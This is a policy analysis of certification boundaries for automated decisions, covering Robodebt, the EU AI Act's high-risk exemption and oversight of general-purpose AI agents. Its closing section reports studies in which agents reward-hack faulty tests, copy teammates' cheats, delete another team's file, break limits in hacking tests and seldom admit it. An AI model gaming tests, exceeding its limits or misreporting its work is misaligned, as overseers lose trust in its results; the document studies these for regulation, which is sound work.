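Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office often had only a total for the year. If the person didn't supply payslips or bank statements, the system spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income. It then compared that figure with what the person had reported and issued a debt for the difference.

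In a hypothetical case, a claimant is unemployed for the first half of the year and receives A$550 a fortnight. She may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing benefit, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She has followed every rule and owes nothing. But the system averages her A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It calculates that she should have received A$100 a fortnight instead of A$550, and bills her for A$5,850.

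Averaging is reliable only if a person earns about the same all year. People who claim benefits often don't, because they move between casual jobs or claim only while they are out of work. For people like this claimant, the errors all went in the government's favour, so they did not cancel out across the scheme.

Previously, compliance officers investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

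In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government returned the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

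The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation, but the proposal to the cabinet left this out. Tribunal members later rejected averaged debts, and the agency did not appeal, which kept the question out of the courts. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts. It found that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

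### What Robodebt means for the low-risk label

Each debt was small to the treasury, but the average claim was about A$4,070 per person, roughly 15 weeks of the basic unemployment payment for a single adult at the time. A regulator that judges severity by a fixed sum would miss how serious such a debt is for the person who owes it, so the limit has to depend on what the people affected can afford to lose.

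The debts were also reversible in theory, since anyone with the right payslips could have one cancelled. In practice, correction depended on people who had lost their records, didn't understand the letter or were afraid to argue with the agency that paid their rent. An error is easy to correct only if the agency can find and fix it without waiting for a complaint.

A simple rule can be easy to understand without being low-risk. The Robodebt software did what its designers intended. A test that compared its output with the averaging formula would have found no errors, however many cases it covered. A comparison with payslips would have exposed the problem quickly, because payslips were evidence of what people had earned. The law and the facts, rather than the specification, have to determine which answers are correct.

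The Canadian questionnaire would have covered Robodebt, because the directive covers systems that use fixed rules, but the department would have answered the questions itself. Officials who believed that people owed the money could have rated the effect on those people's finances as slight, as Employment and Social Development Canada did for its own model. At Level II or above, an outside expert would have examined the system, though the department could still have launched it over the expert's objections.

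The German ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped the scheme either, because calculating a debt from a person's income involves no choice between outcomes. The requirement for a legal basis would have been more useful, since the government would have had to point to a provision that allowed automatic debt notices, but Parliament might have passed such a provision without noticing the averaging rule. Article 22 would have entitled many recipients to some safeguard, but a human reviewer who applied the same formula would have confirmed the same debt.

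The Robodebt commission recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. For Robodebt, the expert review would have meant having a social security lawyer check one line of arithmetic.

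## The EU AI Act's exemption from the high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, imposes extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other AI largely alone. Even a system built for a use on the high-risk list can be exempt from those duties if it plays only a minor part in a decision. Just as Canadian departments score their own systems, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) decides whether this exemption applies. Nobody has to confirm that decision before the system goes on sale.

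### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product law. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, sets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. They cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things. The Act therefore reuses an existing certification boundary.

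In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not, unless a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open.

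The amendment also exempts products that need outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference. It moves industrial machinery to a separate law, which must contain matching AI requirements by August 2028. Drones and cars already had their own laws, so the Act directly adds little to the rules on them.

The other route to high-risk status is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area count, such as ranking job applicants or checking who is entitled to a public benefit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that assesses companies for credit, which is not high-risk because the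 list covers only the creditworthiness of people. Loan size is not a criterion, so a system that assesses companies for €2 million loans can fall outside the high-risk class even though one that assesses people for €2,000 loans falls inside it.

A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, as with a recruitment tool that only supports a recruiter (WSGR Data Advisor, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026). In this respect the Act is stricter than the American rules for medical software and Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to solely automated decisions. But it is narrower than the Canadian directive in that it covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. A formula written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging, would probably fall outside the Act even if it harmed many people.

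The European Commission reviews the list every year and can amend it without the full legislative process. Under Article 7, it can add a use only within the existing eight areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. It must weigh how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how autonomously the system acts and how reversible the result is, among other factors. Because the EU considers severity, exposure and reversibility when it writes the list, providers do not have to estimate them for each system.

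### High-risk does not always mean certified

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and make sure it is accurate enough. For most listed uses, the provider then checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, may need an outside assessor, and their providers can often avoid one by following official technical standards.

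Even on the product route, some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products instead of using an outside body, if they follow official standards in full. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Those standards are late, so manufacturers mostly cannot use this option yet.

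| Type of system | High-risk? | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a product that needs outside assessment | Yes | An outside body, or the manufacturer where product law allows it |
| Listed use: biometrics | Yes | The provider or an outside body, depending partly on the standards followed |
| Listed use: the other seven areas | Yes | The provider |
| Listed use, but exempt under Article 6(3) | No | Nobody; the provider records its reasons and registers the system |
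| Any other permitted use | No | Nobody |

Some AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, do not need certification. If the tool's provider could claim the exemption, it would save the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, but not the cost of certification, which the tool does not need.

### Four ways off the list

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The law required the European Commission to publish guidelines explaining these conditions, with examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, it then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised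 a final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to be out as of early December 2026. It will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The draft contains contrasting cases for each condition:

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
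| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Looks for inconsistencies in completed benefit checks | Looks for inconsistencies in hiring by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Prepares an assessment | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends a result in the individual case |

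The visa example shows that a small difference in what a system does can decide whether it is exempt. The exempt system may scan, index and sort documents, but it may not hide any of them or suggest how credible they are. This makes sense because an official can correct a misfiled document but cannot weigh one that never appears on the screen. Similarly, for recruitment, the European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk, while WSGR Data Advisor reports that a system may be exempt if it only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. A search tool that puts the candidates it scores highest at the top would be hard to classify as exempt.

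The condition on finished work allows corrections that don't change the result. If a caseworker has refused a benefit, software may make the letter clearer or link each conclusion to the evidence, but it may not change the applicant's legal or economic position. The condition on past decisions permits slightly more. The software can flag a refusal that looks unusual compared with similar cases, and an official may then reverse it after a thorough review. It may not derive its own criteria from old decisions and apply them to new cases. Otherwise, if a department's past decisions were unfair, the software could repeat that unfairness in the name of consistency.

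A preparatory task must come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. Providing general information about the law qualifies, but giving an opinion on the case does not. A summary could fall between the two. Software that shortens a 200-page asylum file to two pages makes no recommendation, but it determines which facts the official reads first. The condition is meant for tools such as indexing and search, so a provider would need a good argument that it covers such a summary.

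The four conditions concern a system's role in a decision, and the European Commission confirms that the provider need not assess harm separately. The exemption treats an indexing tool for asylum claims the same as one for school applications, although a lost document can have far worse consequences in an asylum case. It also sets no limit on errors, so a filing system that misplaces one document in 50 can meet the same condition as one that misplaces one in a million.

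### Profiling and divided systems

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting from people's records who will be good at a job is profiling, but grouping them by age or height may not be.

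The rule protects everyone the system evaluates, including staff. The software in the table's hiring example checks whether recruiters have departed from company policy. It would normally meet the condition on past decisions, but it loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters. According to the European Commission, customs software that assesses a shipment by its route, contents and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates the goods.

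This exception makes the exemption much smaller than the four conditions suggest. Many tools in areas such as policing, hiring and lending are useful because they predict how somebody will behave, so the tools that remain exempt mostly handle paperwork. Canada's model for sorting benefit recalculations, which the department rated Level I, would probably be high-risk in the EU because it closes individual cases as well as preparing them for an official. This is true whether or not its predictions also count as profiling.

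A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose a company sells three modules for hiring. One extracts qualifications from CVs, one removes duplicates and one ranks the applicants. The first two might be exempt by themselves, but if the company sells all three to work together, the whole product is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a listed use. A part can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

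One passage of the draft goes further and denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude a duplicate finder that an agent calls, even if the agent had nothing to do with a listed use. The broader explanation elsewhere in the draft limits the rule to components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose, which is more sensible. The final guidelines should use that wording in both places.

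### Why intended purpose matters

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore classify a system before anyone uses it. The weakness is that two identical programs can fall on different sides of the boundary because their providers describe them differently.

General-purpose systems are especially awkward to classify because the same system can write poems and rank job applicants. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by leaving the purpose vague. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

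Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to keep an AI system out of the high-risk class. If a chatbot's terms forbid its use in hiring, but the company's website shows a manager using it to choose between two applicants, the chatbot would count as high-risk. To avoid this, the company would have to remove the example and state the limit clearly in all of its material.

This rule closes an obvious loophole, but it fits poorly with the Act's wording. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside a system's intended purpose, so a provider could argue that a foreseeable use is not necessarily an intended one. The Commission would presumably answer that a company which sells a system for everything intends each of its ordinary uses. That argument is persuasive for a product advertised as a complete office assistant but less so for a bare text generator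 with no suggested uses, and a court may eventually have to decide the question.

Clear limits on a system's use also move responsibility to the customer. If a company excludes hiring from its chatbot's intended uses and an employer adapts the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original company must normally help by supplying documents and technical access. Under the 2026 amendment, however, it does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A small employer could then have little of the information it needs to fulfil its duties as a provider.

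### The fight over registration

Before putting the system on the market, a provider that claims the exemption must write down why it applies and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft, the written assessment has to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, name the condition the system meets, and explain why the system does not profile people. National authorities can demand to see the assessment.

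In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Providers would still have had to write the assessment, but an authority could have asked for it only after learning of the system some other way. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that this would tempt providers to claim the exemption wrongly. The European Parliament and Council shortened the form but kept the duty, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

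Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. They must still give their name, the system's name and purpose, the condition they rely on and whether the system is on the market. A job applicant who looks up a recruitment tool could therefore learn that its provider considers its task preparatory, but not why. Police, migration and border systems go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

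Keeping the register was the right decision, but removing the summary was a mistake. Providers already have to write down their reasons, so copying a few sentences into a form would have been little extra work. Those sentences would have helped outsiders find doubtful claims and given the Commission evidence for revising the conditions. The Commission can add or change conditions when it has "concrete and reliable evidence", and must delete one when such evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. A register of names and condition letters provides less of that evidence.

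The registration article formally applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk or exempt apply only later, so it is unclear who must register in the meantime.

### The new dates and the systems already on sale

The high-risk rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For the product route, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delays to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

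The delay has a lasting effect because the rules mostly do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect. If a provider puts a tool for ranking job applicants on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This includes copies sold in 2029, provided the first copy was lawfully on sale before the rules took effect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

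This second exemption depends on when a system was launched, regardless of its risk or its role in a decision. It may discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigns a mediocre system brings it under the full rules. Companies update AI products often, so many products will probably lose the exemption before long. How soon will depend on which updates authorities treat as significant.

### How many systems are high-risk

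When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. But in a survey of 113 European AI start-ups published in December 2022, at least a third expected their systems to be high-risk.

The best-known attempt to count high-risk systems came from appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI. In 2023 it classified 106 AI systems used in business under the rules then proposed. It rated 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on how many of the unclassified systems were high-risk.

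Even the lower figure is above the Commission's range, but this does not show that the Commission was wrong, because the 106 systems were not a random sample of AI in Europe. The study also came out before lawmakers settled the exemption and narrowed the definition of safety components, and both changes should reduce the share of high-risk systems. The study is now useful mainly as history, although its 40 per cent of unclear cases still suggests that these rules are hard to apply.

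The European Commission now says only that "most" AI systems pose limited or no risk. The register will eventually show the number of systems that providers have classed as high-risk or exempt under Annex III, but not their share of all AI systems, because nobody has to register the rest.

### Whether providers should judge their own systems

There are strong practical reasons to let providers classify their own systems. The EU has already postponed the high-risk rules, partly because its authorities were not ready. If officials also had to approve every program that finds duplicates or converts scanned forms into text, these harmless tools would wait in the same queue as systems that need close attention. The provider knows what its system does and can classify it at little cost. If the task is truly minor, a mistaken classification does little harm.

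The arrangement fits the conditions that Carnahan and Phelps set for a supplier's declaration, at least on paper. The exempt tasks should have mild consequences, and authorities can order a provider to correct a wrong classification. They can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaching their duties.

The main objection is that providers have a financial reason to interpret the conditions generously. Suppose compliance would cost a company €100,000 and an authority examines one exempt system in 20. A company that cares only about money would be deterred by a fine of more than €2 million, because a 5 per cent chance of a €2 million fine costs it €100,000 on average. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits, so a company with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000, or an average of €7,500 at the same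 inspection rate. The fine for misclassification is also aimed at providers that meant to evade the rules, and one that can plausibly claim an honest mistake would first receive an order to comply.

This calculation exaggerates the temptation, because most companies care about their reputation and about obeying the law. But honest providers can also misclassify their systems, because "narrow", "preparatory" and "materially influence" all require judgement. appliedAI had nothing to gain from the answer and still could not classify two in five of the systems it assessed. A New York City law on hiring software left employers to decide whether it covered them, and very few published the audits it required.

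A wrongly exempted system is also hard to notice. Its provider does not have to keep the logs or report the serious incidents that the high-risk rules require. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that from December 2027 certain organisations will have to assess the effects on people's rights before they use a listed high-risk system. They will not have to do this for an exempt system. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software affected the result, so the authority cannot rely on complaints to find the mistake.

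Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders about the most capable AI models, which a separate part of the Act covers. Its signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The same remedy would suit the exemption in Article 6(3). Authorities should examine a random sample of exemptions soon after registration, without having to approve every one. They should start with claims that a system only performs a preparatory task, since these require the most judgement.

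Stricter control of the exemption would not amount to certification. A provider that correctly classifies its hiring tool as high-risk must do far more work, but usually no outside body checks that work before the tool goes on sale.

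## General-purpose AI agents

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, but a general-purpose AI agent has no single purpose. The same agent may repair a company's website, pay its suppliers and answer its customers. Its provider cannot list in advance every place, user and input it will encounter, so it has no fixed operating domain. The draft EU guidelines on general-purpose systems assign the whole agent a single classification. A regulator that wants to exempt the agent's harmless actions from prior approval, but not the rest, has to draw the certification boundary between individual actions.

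Sorting agents by their tools is less useful when one tool allows many kinds of action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, uses the term "action-space" for everything an agent's tools and permissions let it do. An agent that can only read one database has a small action-space. But computer-use agents click and type on an ordinary computer, so a single permission lets them do almost anything an office worker could do on a screen. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that identical standards for very different agents would create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others.

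### What agents do in practice

In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 agent actions, used earlier to compare risk and autonomy, Claude classified 80 per cent as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent as having some human involvement. It classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude rated 73 per cent of the actions as involving a human, which is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked the ratings, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. People therefore probably played no part in at least 27 per cent of the actions, or about 270,000 of the sample.

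The 0.8 per cent is the share of individual actions that were irreversible, and a job can involve many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one, but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually test a change before they release it, so the share may be higher in sales or finance. The figures also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected riskier uses to become more common.

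People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step of a long job is tedious, and users do it less as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

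Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on clinicians who accepted bad advice also support it. Watching an agent and interrupting it works less well when its actions are hard to undo. A programmer who interrupts an agent can discard a half-written file, but a bookkeeper who interrupts one after it has paid the wrong supplier must ask for the money back. There is still a good case for requiring approval before irreversible actions, which are few enough for people to review properly.

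A separate Anthropic study of coding sessions found that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A rule about which individual actions need prior approval would therefore apply mostly to decisions users already leave to the agent.

### Certificates for levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by what is left for the user to do:

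| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
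| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could look up the certificate before working with the agent.

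The certificate would cover a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool for changing a database, though a small change might need only a quick review. This approach suits an agent built for one document editor. But a computer-use agent's environment changes whenever somebody installs a program, and the certifier would have to decide which changes require review or renewal.

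To measure an agent's level, the certifier would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, say 90 per cent, it would be at level 5. If not, the certifier would repeat the tasks with a person giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeded. An agent that stops and waits for consent would fail the first round and pass the second, which correctly puts it at level 4. But an agent that never asks anyone and fails four tasks in ten would also fail the first round. If it needed advice to reach 90 per cent, it would end up at level 3, although nothing in its design makes it consult anyone. The autonomy case would have to rule out this error, because the test alone can't distinguish an agent designed to wait for people from one that performs badly without their help.

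These certificates have only been proposed. Autonomy and risk are separate scales, so a regulator would also need a rule for the actions themselves.

### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

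IMDA asks companies to estimate how bad an error would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on factors such as the field of work, access to sensitive data and whether anyone can undo the action. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted material on the web. Companies should then require human approval at "significant checkpoints", including high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Where possible, they should enforce limits in software, for example by blocking access to the payment system, because an agent with access might misuse it even if instructed to leave it alone.

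The framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its own internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was practical:

- **60 per cent of requests**, including password resets and requests for access. The agent handles them with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
- **30 per cent**, including failed connections between systems. The agent finds the probable cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve it.
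- **10 per cent**, including security changes and new software releases. The agent does not touch them.

This is a small-scale certification boundary that the company set for itself. It is a sensible start, but two of its categories are hard to separate. Dayos lets the agent handle "access requests" alone and reserves "permission modifications" for people, yet granting access normally modifies someone's permissions. Dayos also counts everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, but if a password reset lets in an impostor who copies files, a second reset cannot undo the copying. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

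Other companies in the framework set narrower limits. At Bank of Singapore, agents read tax returns and company reports and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and people make the decision.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage standards for secure agents that can work with one another. NIST writes standards but does not license products. It has also searched the records of earlier agent tests for cheating, including what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in real work. Staff confirmed each reported case by hand and warned that their search tool might have missed others. Such checks matter for any future certificate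 because an agent that looked up the answers has not shown that it can do the job.

### Permission before a deployment or an action

Two papers from 2026 propose stricter approval requirements. In one, *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes that an authority decide whether an AI system may operate for a specific purpose in a specific country. The authority would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each score would have to reach its own minimum. If every minimum were 70, a system with scores of 95, 90, 85, 92 and 60 would fail, even though its average is 84. A system that passes would receive a digitally signed certificate, which hospitals or insurers could check automatically and the authority could revoke.

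Saparning calls the paper a blueprint, but it has a basic fault. It defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, then requires that score to exceed a minimum. Taken literally, this means only sufficiently dangerous systems could pass. The score for third-party effects has the same problem. Making 100 the safest result would easily fix both scores, but an authority could not use the formula as written.

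In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) applies a similar rule to each action. The agent may act only if the action meets every required condition. Otherwise it must wait, ask for more information or escalate. The hard stops in Utah's medical pilots work in much the same way.

In Lavi's hypothetical case, a platform's AI proposes to suspend a user's account. Automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse and high model confidence produce a score above the platform's threshold, so an ordinary system would suspend the account. But nobody has checked whether someone else had taken over the user's device. If that check is a required condition, the case goes to a person regardless of the score.

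Lavi proves that a weighted score cannot guarantee this result, because enough good signals can outweigh a missing one. The proof is correct but modest, since a score with four yes-or-no signals worth 0.25 each and a threshold of 1 does require all four. Lavi accepts that such a score is a hard rule. The paper offers a formal argument but no data, and it leaves to others the difficult part, which is writing the conditions for every kind of action a general-purpose agent might take.

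### A chain of harmless actions

Suppose a housing association has 400 people waiting for a flat and asks an agent to keep the list up to date. The agent does the following:

1. It reads the list and finds 60 applicants who have not been in touch for a year.
2. It emails them to ask whether they still want a flat.
3. After two weeks, it marks the 22 who have not replied as "inactive".
4. It sets the list to show only active applicants.
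5. When a flat becomes free, it drafts an offer to the first person shown. A member of staff signs it.

One of the 22 had reached the top of the list after six years, but she was in hospital when the email came. She has lost the flat, although nobody decided to refuse her. Staff can undo steps 3 and 4 with a click, but only until someone else moves in.

A boundary based on irreversibility would stop the agent at the wrong step. If the threshold were 0.50 on the scale from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a person would have to approve a polite email and would see no reason to object. The database change that led to the applicant losing her home would need no approval, because staff can roll it back. Anthropic's measurements would not reveal the problem either, because the company rated each action separately and could not reconstruct how the actions combined.

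| Proposal | Status | Effect on the housing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | Proposal | Up to level 3, staff discuss the plan and may spot the flaw; at levels 4 and 5 nobody has to |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Staff approve the emails and the offer; they catch the flaw only if they assess the whole task beforehand |
| AI Deployment Authorisation | Blueprint | The authority may catch it if the application says "housing allocation", but probably not if it says "office work" |
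| Right-to-Act | Formal argument | Stops step 3 if one condition is that the applicant has confirmed withdrawing |

Singapore's framework comes close to covering this case. It warns that one early error can grow over later steps, as when a made-up inventory figure leads an agent to order far too many goods. But the housing agent made no such error, since each step worked as intended. The person who signs the offer provides little protection, because the list on their screen no longer includes the applicant.

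The surest remedy is a rule about the result of the agent's whole sequence of actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, whose work Lavi describes, have formalised policies that apply to an agent's entire path of actions. The association could require a person to confirm any sequence that removes an applicant from the list staff use, whether the agent deletes the name, changes a label or applies a filter. The software could compare the visible list before and after each job and hold the job if anyone had disappeared. Nobody has to predict how the agent will work, but somebody must know in advance which outcomes to protect, as people usually do for housing, benefits or pay.

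### Whether good conduct carries over

An agent that behaves well on harmless tasks might earn permission for serious ones if its good behavior carried over. Most of the evidence, however, is about agents that misbehave once and then do so again.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, typically by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a shared record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

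Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

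So most of the habit disappeared when the conversation containing the earlier cheat was cleared. Of 68 agents who were told that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. This supports tying a certificate to the exact prompts, since one ordinary sentence can change how an agent behaves. It also means that a clean record in one setting is weak evidence about the next. However, all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the experiments did not vary the stakes.

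Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares models on a wider range of ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent had to free space in a shared store of files and deleted a large file that another team was using. The share of runs with cheating differed enormously:

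| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A regulator could reasonably use this evidence to bar the last two models from unsupervised work. The low scores are harder to interpret because each is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The first model would be safe for most jobs but unsuitable for one, so a regulator needs the result for each scenario.

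*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives this some support, finding that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Honesty on easy tasks is weaker evidence of how a model will behave when the stakes are higher, because the model may have had no incentive to cheat.

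Models also rank differently for good behaviour in different tests, so a ranking from one kind of task may not hold for another. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, checked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where agents had to stay within set limits. All five models broke the rules at least once. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were fairly close, at 9.1 and 11.4 per cent. Yet in a separate study that Vaid cites, Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

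AISI's cheating rates are lower bounds, because the program that looked for cheating could miss cases. Researchers could not rely on asking the models afterwards instead, because the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

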